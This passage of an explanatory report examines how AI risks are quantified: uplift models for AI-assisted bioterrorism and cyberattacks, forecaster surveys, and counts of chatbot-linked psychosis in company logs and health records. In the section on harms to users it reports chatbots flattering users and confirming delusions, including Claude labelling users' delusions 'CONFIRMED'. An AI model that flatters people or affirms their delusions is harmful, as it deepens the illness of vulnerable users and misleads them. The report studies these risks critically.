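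The relative risk falls below five because some of the risk comes from people and accidents that AI doesn't affect, not because the other steps are difficult. If novices were the only source of risk, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would multiply the risk by five even if the rest of the plan worked only once in a million attempts. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a very large uplift in an attacker's knowledge may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard, which is true of the risk difference but not of the relative risk.

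Small uplifts can also compound. If AI leads to 50% more attackers, 50% more attempts per attacker, a 50% higher success rate and 50% more harm per success, expected harm rises about fivefold.

### Righetti's conversion of a trial result into deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, uses this method to convert a hypothetical trial result into deaths per year. It covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

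The hypothetical AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. Righetti then estimates the inputs below for three groups of people. Arrows show the inputs that change with AI.

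| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
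| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (product of the rows) | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The report labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but its totals can be reproduced only if these percentages are the share who get through. The products add up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). These results imply a relative risk of 7 and a risk difference of 0.9 percentage points. The number needed to harm (NNH) is 111 world-years, meaning one extra epidemic on average for every 111 years that the world has such an AI without added safeguards.

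The last input is the number of deaths per epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million. He reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 12,000 extra deaths are about 0.15 per 100,000 people, compared with 8.9 per 100,000 for suicide. Valued at a US government figure of $8.75 million per life, they amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year.

However, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000. The figures differ because 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results, and a few simulations with enormous death tolls pull the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal curve, a common assumption for quantities with a long upper tail, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. Expected harm is an average, so these higher figures are the ones to weigh against the cost of a safeguard.

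Only about a third of the increase in epidemic risk comes directly from the hypothetical trial. If the graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that the same AI would also double the biologists' success rate, multiply everyone else's by ten, and double the number of people without PhDs who try. He stresses that these changes reinforce each other. In his simulations, a 10% success rate among graduates leads to fewer than 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the share of graduates who try to 1 in a million leads to fewer than 33,000, but the two together lead to more than 100,000.

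The inputs also imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide make a serious attempt, and that such an attempt by a biologist with a PhD happens about once every 22 years. These biologists account for three quarters of the risk without AI, so the baseline depends mostly on how often a highly trained scientist becomes a terrorist. One or two more cases in recent decades would have changed the estimate a lot. Righetti rates the evidence on this input as low and notes that security services may have better data.

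It is also unclear whether a trial's risk difference or its relative risk would stay the same in the wider population. Suppose a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 16.6%. If the difference of 10 percentage points carries over, the graduates' rate rises from 1% to 11%, as in Righetti's scenario. If the ratio of 2.5 carries over, their rate rises only to 2.5%, and the yearly risk rises to 0.21% instead of 0.47%. A trial can't show which is right, because its participants have a supplied laboratory and a fixed schedule, while real attackers may give up sooner. Righetti estimates that among those willing to work on a virus for a month, only 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

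The report also gives lower estimates, which are the median answers of six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) who reviewed it. In these estimates, the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which implies one extra epidemic per 200 world-years, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists expected AI to produce far fewer capable people than Righetti did, with a median estimate of 350,000 compared with 981,000.

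All eleven had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, so their broad agreement with him is weak support. They also disagreed with each other, and for several inputs one person's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

In a more severe scenario, AI also helps attackers find a virus as dangerous as the one that caused COVID-19. The yearly risk rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths rises to 52,000 a year because each epidemic is deadlier. Reporting only the number of epidemics would miss most of this effect.

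### Asking forecasters for the yearly risk directly

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the risk directly instead of modeling it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

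The relative risk is 5 and the risk difference is 1.2 percentage points. The number needed to harm (NNH) is 1 / 0.012, or about 83 world-years per extra epidemic. Four in five epidemics in a world with such an AI would be excess cases. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the extra risk amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

A figure in world-years is an average over many imaginary copies of the world, so it's very hard to check. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone decide which estimate was better.

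Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found that it already had. With that condition met, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied that the risk was 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked another panel about a very similar event in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people may overstate how much a test result would change their minds.

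The later survey used the same panel that had overestimated Active Site's results. Parry and colleagues asked its members to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, adding one outbreak per 250 world-years. The risk may have risen less than the success rate partly because the question counted accidental releases, which help for novices would hardly affect. If 50% of novices succeeded, the median forecast rose to 1.3%.

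Forecasters thought that a 20-point rise in success would add 0.4 points to the yearly risk, while Righetti calculated that a 10-point rise would add 0.9. His estimate covers only attacks by very small groups, and the comparison is rough because the tasks and the size of the outbreak differ. Still, it shows that people who accept the same trial result can differ severalfold in how much risk they think it adds for the public.

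Most forecasts changed little after the forecasters saw the real trial result. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues read as greater consensus, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some may have just followed the group.

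### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Trials are too slow to repeat for every model, so Murray and colleagues propose a way to estimate risk from benchmark scores. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of completing each step, and the damage per success.
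3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on particular benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how the numbers in the second step would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range of results.

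The fifth step turns a test score into a risk. Once experts have answered, evaluators can put a new AI model's score into the same risk model without convening another panel. The output could be a statement such as "if a model scores above 60%, there is a 90% chance that it will add at least $1 billion to yearly damage."

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage, and an AI that could solve every task in the two chosen benchmarks raised it further. In the models, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack, in proportions that differed between scenarios. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. The models divide an attack into 14 types of action, and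 AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

A benchmark stops being useful for this purpose once models solve nearly all of it. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, because the best models already solved about 93% of it, and instead used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Of two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. None of the earlier models they list had completed it. But a 60% success rate in a fixed simulation doesn't mean that 60% of attacks on real companies would succeed.

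Anterola and colleagues estimate from this capability that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. Their baseline is $500 billion, so the relative risk is only 1.14. They chose most of the inputs themselves and split the baseline among types of attack so that the parts would add up to $500 billion. The estimate is proportional to the baseline, so it falls to about $14 billion if the true baseline is $100 billion. They are confident only that the extra damage would exceed $1 billion, which holds across the baseline's whole range.

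The paper also tries to apply the six steps to biological attacks but finds too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Existing tests mostly cover the knowledge an attacker needs in the early stages. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later stages, which require hands-on skill and equipment. The paper gives a formula for the probability of success but no values for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack.

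Righetti filled the same gaps with his own judgement, and the two decisions are compatible. Anterola and colleagues wanted a limit that outsiders could check and that might one day bind every company. No one can derive such a limit from guesses about how many people want to start an epidemic. A government deciding whether to fund biosecurity needs less certainty, and would be better off with Righetti's range than with no estimate.

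### Opinions in the form of measurements

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 1.05% looks like a measurement but is largely based on opinions. Those opinions differ widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risks, reports that superforecasters gave a median of 0.01% for human extinction from an engineered pathogen, while biosecurity specialists gave 1%.

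Expertise doesn't settle these disagreements, and it didn't help in the one recent case we can check. The virologists in Active Site's forecasting survey predicted that 30% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results of 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The groups were small, so this may not hold in general. But virologists know laboratory work far better than anyone knows the intentions of future terrorists, so we should trust their estimates of those intentions even less.

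Analysts can add more false precision when they combine opinions. Reporting on a workshop of 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although this is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. An analyst who overestimates how much AI helps in the laboratory may well also overestimate how many people will attempt an attack because of it. If three inputs could each be ten times too high or too low and the errors always go in the same direction, the range for their product spans a factor of a million, compared with about 3,000 if the errors are independent.

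The usual reply is that companies and governments already act on such estimates without writing them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company policy that sets its limit at "material uplift", which the company would measure in trials. The policy doesn't define how much uplift is material, so someone will eventually have to decide whether 3 or 10 points is too much, based on how they think each point changes the risk.

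The unstated estimate is sometimes easy to calculate. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $8.75 million per life, an epidemic costs about $22 trillion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than about 1 in 22,000. A company that declines is acting as if the reduction would be smaller, or as if most of those deaths were not its concern. Righetti's risk difference is about 200 times larger than 1 in 22,000, so a safeguard that removed most of the extra risk would be worth buying unless his inputs were very wrong in the same direction.

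This reply shows that decision-makers can't avoid estimating the risk, but not that any particular estimate is accurate. A published number can even do harm if readers forget how it was derived, because "1.05%" is easier to quote than a range from 0.15% to 12.75%. The numbers are most useful when the decision would be the same across nearly the whole range, as with the billion-dollar safeguard, and they aren't precise enough to support a rule that permits a risk of 1.0% and forbids 1.1%.

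Murray and colleagues add that people can discover their mistakes when they state estimates as numbers. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and yearly losses hardly change, the model is wrong. This check works for cybercrime because it happens every day, although it would be hard to tell a 14% increase from a change in reporting. Jackson and colleagues note that sources disagree widely about damages and that incident records often leave out what AI contributed. For epidemics, researchers can check only the inputs to the risk estimate, not the final risk. A trial can test the estimate of how many graduates could make a virus, and intelligence agencies could perhaps check how many people try.

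### Attackers and defenders who adapt

All these models describe a single moment, but attackers and defenders both respond to AI and to each other. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of firms and 2% succeed, for 20 successful attacks. AI raises the success rate to 4%, which doubles successful attacks to 40. The firms then use AI to find and fix weaknesses, which lowers the success rate to 2.5%. But AI has also made attempts cheaper, so criminals now make 2,000 a year, and 50 succeed. An analyst who tracked only the success rate would miss this increase in successful attacks, because the rate has fallen almost to its original level.

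Anterola and colleagues assume in their cyber estimate that defenders gain nothing from AI. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most for common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, which defenders already use AI to stop. These attacks account for 73% of the extra damage. If defenders prevented half of the extra damage from these attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Preventing three quarters would reduce it to $30.7 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers.

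Defences change the biological estimates even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had to stop offering their most advanced models for download and prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and if DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. But they couldn't recall models people had already downloaded, and some suppliers might ignore the law.

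Attackers can also change weapons. Righetti suggests that many would-be attackers give up on biology because explosives are easier. If AI drew some of them to viruses, there would be more biological attempts and fewer bombings. A model of biological attacks alone counts the new risk without subtracting the harm those people would otherwise have done. A first successful attack could also inspire imitators and lead governments to tighten controls, and the net effect on the next year's risk is unknown.

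Modellers have trouble representing how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Many use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each probability depends on others, and Jackson and colleagues explain that the standard kind can't contain loops. A standard network can therefore show defenders responding to attackers, but not attackers responding in turn. Modellers can extend it, for example by adding a separate copy for each month, but every copy needs its own inputs, and there is hardly any evidence on how quickly either side adapts.

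Adaptation also makes the forecasts harder to judge. If governments require screening because of a high estimate and no epidemic follows, the estimate may have been wrong or the screening may have worked. When forecasters state their assumptions about defences, as the experts did for their 1.25% and 0.4% figures, later readers can at least see which figure applied.

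## Counting harms among people who use AI

Analysts have to model deliberate epidemics because there are hardly any cases to count. But there are cases of harm among ordinary users, such as psychosis and suicide. Journalists write about them, AI companies see signs of them in conversations, and psychiatrists record them in patients' notes. The hard part is using these cases to estimate the risk.

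### What a rate needs

To calculate a rate of first psychotic episodes among chatbot users, researchers need a case definition and a period. They divide the number of users who met the case definition during the period by the person-years that users at risk spent under observation. The denominator excludes users with an earlier psychosis, because they can't have a first episode.

The result is an incidence rate, which counts new cases. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at one time or during a short period, however long ago it began. An illness that lasts for decades can be common even if few people develop it each year, so a high prevalence is weak evidence that something new is causing it.

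A case of chatbot-related psychosis is hard to define because "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients who use chatbots, describes "AI-associated psychosis" as a label for reports in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot. The label covers both new illnesses and flare-ups of old ones, including cases in which the timing was a coincidence.

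The definition of "AI psychosis" includes the exposure, AI use, so the risk among non-users is zero by definition and the relative risk is infinite, even if chatbots are harmless. To estimate an effect, researchers have to count all psychoses in the same way among users and non-users, and record AI use separately. The best-known counts of AI harm don't do this, so researchers can't estimate the risk caused by AI from any of them alone.

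### News reports and incident databases

News reports are the weakest basis for a count. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Alexandre Hudon of the Université de Montréal and colleagues searched Google News for psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. They screened the first 100 results for each search and kept 71 articles in English or French, which described 36 different cases. They note that without a denominator, their percentages do not estimate incidence, prevalence or risk.

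Most of the percentages describe articles rather than cases. The abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the team found only 36 cases in total, so the 61 must be articles. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 concerned a death. If all 19 were about one boy's suicide, and the other two were each about a different teenager who survived, deaths would make up 90% of the articles but a third of the cases.

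Journalists also choose which cases to cover. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and families are probably much more likely to sue after a death than after a few weeks of distress. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

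Incident databases collect this kind of report. One entry in the OECD's database, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers a whole study of psychiatric records in Denmark. The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, and the database counts them all as one incident. According to the entry's AI-written explanation, chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health, although the researchers say they did not show cause and effect.

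An incident total is a count of reported events, and one event can be a single death or a study of 54,000 people. The total rises when AI does more harm, but also when journalists write more about AI. Dividing it by the number of AI users would not give a risk, because the numerator is not a number of people.

### What developers see in their logs

AI companies have the denominator that journalists lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the percentages had not changed, about 630,000 people a week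 would be in the first group and 1.35 million in the second. But OpenAI published no new percentages with the February figure, and it had warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially.

These shares are one-week prevalences of warning signs in what people type. They do not measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies or how many people it harmed, so a person who was already ill and got an excellent reply counts the same as one whom the chatbot encouraged in a delusion.

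Comparing the 0.07% with the number of new psychoses in a year is also a mistake. In a stable population, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average duration of the illness. Jongsma and colleagues found 21.4 new psychoses per 100,000 adults per year. At that rate, if a psychosis lasted a little over three years on average, about 70 in every 100,000 adults, or 0.07%, would be ill at any one time. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure includes mania and many people who are ill won't show it in a chat. But OpenAI could have found a share of this size even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

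False alarms are another difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to flag some harmless conversations in order to catch a useful share of the worrying ones. Suppose that 250 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects 80% of them, or 200 people. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the other users, it adds 500 more. The total is 700 per million, or 0.07%, although the true share is 0.025% and five out of seven flagged users have no such signs. Someone who knows the system's error rates can correct for this:

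True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.07% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.025%. OpenAI didn't publish error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't make this correction.

The yearly figure also depends on whether the same people show signs each week, so it can't be derived from a weekly figure alone. If 0.07% of users show signs each week, the yearly share is 0.07% if they are always the same people, but 3.6%, about 50 times as high, if they are a new random set each week.

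Anthropic's researchers have studied conversations instead of users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

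In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, the graders found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. Some users believed that they were prophets or that a network of people was stalking them, and Claude told them that this was "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of all conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

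The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for chance, not for grading errors. When the team compared the model's grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. But "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, so the share of severe conversations could still be well off. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

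The overall rate also depends on what people use the product for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations. A company whose customers mostly write code could report a low rate per conversation even if its chatbot harmed lonely users.

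### From conversations to people

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so their results are proportions of conversations. To convert these into proportions of people, analysts need to know how many conversations each person has and how the harmful ones are distributed among people.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and every user has 300 conversations a year. If harmful conversations occur independently, a user's chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰, or about 3%. If the same few users have them repeatedly, far fewer people are affected. The table shows this for a million users, who have 300 million conversations a year, 30,000 of them harmful.

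| How the harmful conversations fall | Users with at least one in a year | Share of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 29,600 | 2.96% |
| Ten for each affected user | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| A hundred for each affected user | 300 | 0.03% |

Harms are unlikely to be independent of one another, because someone who has a delusion tends to return to it. OpenAI's estimates give a hint of how strong the clustering is. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If users send 28 messages a week on average (an invented figure), 10,000 users would send 28 flagged messages a week. Those messages would come from seven users sending about four each, rather than from 28 different users. Over a year, the clustering could be much stronger.

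Uneven use has less effect on the total. If half of the users have 10 conversations a year and the other half have 590, and every conversation is equally risky, the share of users with at least one harmful conversation is still 2.9%. But nearly all of the affected people are heavy users, so the average overstates the risk for light users and understates it for heavy users.

If each user has 300 conversations a year, the rate of 0.048% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues found could mean that 13% of users adopt a distorted belief each year. It could also mean only 0.5%, if each affected user has 30 such conversations. Companies could narrow this range by publishing the share of accounts affected in a week, a month and a year. If the yearly share were barely higher than the weekly share, the same people would account for most of the cases. Even the share of users affected would not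 measure the risk of illness, because most people who adopt a false belief from a chat probably don't need a doctor.

### Health records

Medical records are a better source than conversations for counting illness because they contain diagnoses. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). That is 13 per 100,000 patients, with an interval of about 9 to 19 that accounts only for chance.

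This figure is the share of mental health patients with a recorded case over about 40 months. The denominator includes patients who never used a chatbot and excludes users who never sought care, so the figure isn't the risk among chatbot users. It also isn't the share of psychoses linked to AI, because many of the patients had illnesses other than psychosis. If 4,000 of the patients had a psychosis, for example, the 28 would make up 0.7% of those cases. That percentage still wouldn't be a population attributable fraction, because some of the 28 would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

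The chatbot made existing symptoms worse in 18 of the 28 patients (64%) and was the subject of the delusions in another six (21%). It rarely set off new symptoms, and it could have started the psychosis in at most about four of the 28 patients. Making an illness worse is a real harm, but researchers would have to measure it as relapses, hospital stays or severity, and compare it with how often patients get worse without AI.

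Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Blaming AI for every AI-themed delusion would have doubled the count. But some of these patients may have used a chatbot without their doctors asking about it.

Among the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She may well be right, but these percentages only describe the makeup of each group. To find the risk for first-episode patients, researchers would have to divide the number who had AI psychosis by the number of all first-episode patients at the hospital. First-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more.

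Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. About 23 of the 40 months fell after the release, so the number of cases per month rose more than fourfold. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about AI psychosis, so the timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was to blame.

The Danish researchers got a higher figure with a broader definition. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how a team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found the words in the notes of 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. That is 70 per 100,000 patients over almost three years, more than five times the Vanderbilt figure. (It equals OpenAI's 0.07%, but that is a share of users in a single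 week.) Much of the gap with Vanderbilt arises because the Danish team also counted problems such as eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Only 11 patients, or 20 per 100,000, had delusions as their main problem.

Doctors in Denmark did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and Østergaard believes the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes. The same records included 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. A count of harmed patients leaves out anyone whose health a chatbot improved, whereas a risk difference would include both effects.

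In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, recalls that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. This is consistent with the Vanderbilt study. Its 28 cases in 40 months amount to about one every six weeks across a large medical centre, so many of the psychiatrists there may not have seen any.

### From a signal to a risk

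Drug regulators have long dealt with the same kind of evidence. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many side effects go unreported, and some patients would have fallen ill without the drug. Regulators therefore look for signals, which are unexpected patterns worth testing, rather than treating the number of reports as the number of harms.

The proportional reporting ratio, a common way to find a signal, is the share of reports about one drug that concern a particular illness, divided by the same share for other drugs. Suppose people could report harms from chatbots, and 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot concerned psychosis, compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about all the others. The ratio would be 15% divided by 5%, or 3. This is not a relative risk, because the denominators are reports, not users. A famous lawsuit could produce the same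 ratio by prompting more families to report psychosis in users of that chatbot.

Researchers then test the signal with a cohort study, following exposed and unexposed people over time and comparing how many fall ill. Suppose they follow a million chatbot users and a million non-users for a year, and find 250 first episodes of psychosis among the users and 200 among the non-users. The relative risk is 1.25 and the risk difference is 5 per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 9.2 per 100,000, so even with two million people the effect is only just distinguishable from chance. If nothing else about the two groups explains the difference, the number needed to harm is 20,000.

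Psychiatric research on chatbots is still mostly at the stage of identifying possible harms. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe a patient whose illness they thought the chatbot contributed to but did not mainly cause. They call for studies that follow whole populations over time to measure how common such harms are.

Such studies will be harder to do for chatbots than for drugs. Pharmacies record who received a drug, and researchers can often link those records to diagnoses. Chatbot companies keep their logs separately from hospitals' records of diagnoses. Voluntary reports may also miss more of the harms from chatbots. People usually dislike the side effects of a drug, but someone who enjoys being told by a chatbot that they are a prophet is unlikely to report it as a harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave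 a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential.

Doctors could provide some of the missing data. Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists regularly ask patients how much they use AI and what for. For research, they would need to ask every patient, including those whose illness seems to have nothing to do with AI. If they ask only patients with delusions about chatbots, the records will show a link between chatbot use and psychosis whether or not one exists.

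## Separating AI's effect from what would have happened anyway

A trial would need about 118,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of first psychotic episodes from 20 to 40 per 100,000 a year, and about 390,000 to detect a rise from 20 to 30. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials of chatbot use, which OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people for four weeks. At a rate of 20 per 100,000 a year, a group of that size would have about 0.015 first episodes in four weeks, or about one in every 66 such trials.

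Researchers therefore need observational studies for rare harms. These studies can cover millions of people, but the participants choose whether to use AI.

### Confounding in a population with a vulnerable minority

Confounding is the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both who is exposed and who is harmed. In a new invented population of 1,000,000, 100,000 people are vulnerable to psychosis, perhaps because of family history or isolation. A chatbot is used by 80% of the vulnerable people and 40% of everyone else. Without a chatbot, the yearly risk of a first episode is 200 per 100,000 for vulnerable people and 10 per 100,000 for everyone else. Using a chatbot multiplies the risk by 1.5 in both groups.

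| | Users | Cases among users | Non-users | Cases among non-users | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable people | 80,000 | 240 | 20,000 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Everyone else | 360,000 | 54 | 540,000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| Whole population | 440,000 | 294 | 560,000 | 94 | 4.0 |

The risk is 66.8 per 100,000 among all users and 16.8 per 100,000 among all non-users, a crude relative risk of 3.98. The chatbot multiplies nobody's risk by more than 1.5, but the crude figure is higher because 18% of users are vulnerable, compared with 3.6% of non-users. Even if the chatbot were harmless, users would have 196 cases and a relative risk of 2.65. Multiplying 2.65 by the true effect of 1.5 gives 3.98.

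The crude risk difference of 50 per 100,000 implies 220 excess cases among the users, but the true number is 98. The crude number needed to harm (NNH) is about 2,000, while the true average is about 4,500. The true NNH also differs widely between groups, at 1,000 for vulnerable people and 20,000 for everyone else.

Confounding can also hide a harm. In the survey by Parikh and colleagues, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people tend to be healthier, so a study that ignored education could find that AI users were as healthy as non-users even if AI was making them ill.

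OpenAI and MIT compared an observed difference between voice and text conversations with a randomised one. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on about 400,000 conversations to find emotional cues, such as users seeking support. Most of the cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. This observed difference alone doesn't show that talking aloud to a chatbot makes people emotional, because people who were already more emotional may have chosen voice.

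In the trial, researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or no topic, which made nine conditions. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the voice groups had more emotional conversations, and they suggest that people who want emotional contact choose voice. The assigned topics, which two thirds of participants had, may explain part of the contrast with people who chose voice themselves, but the result is still a good reason to distrust comparisons between people who chose different products.

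The trial's most worrying finding has the same weakness. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to use it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

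Even the randomised comparisons have weaknesses. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people assigned to text. But voice affected the time spent, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Voice and text users who spent equal time may therefore differ in other ways. In addition, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study.

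The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were on average less lonely and socialised less after four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial only compares kinds of chatbot use with each other, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### Distress that leads to chatbot use

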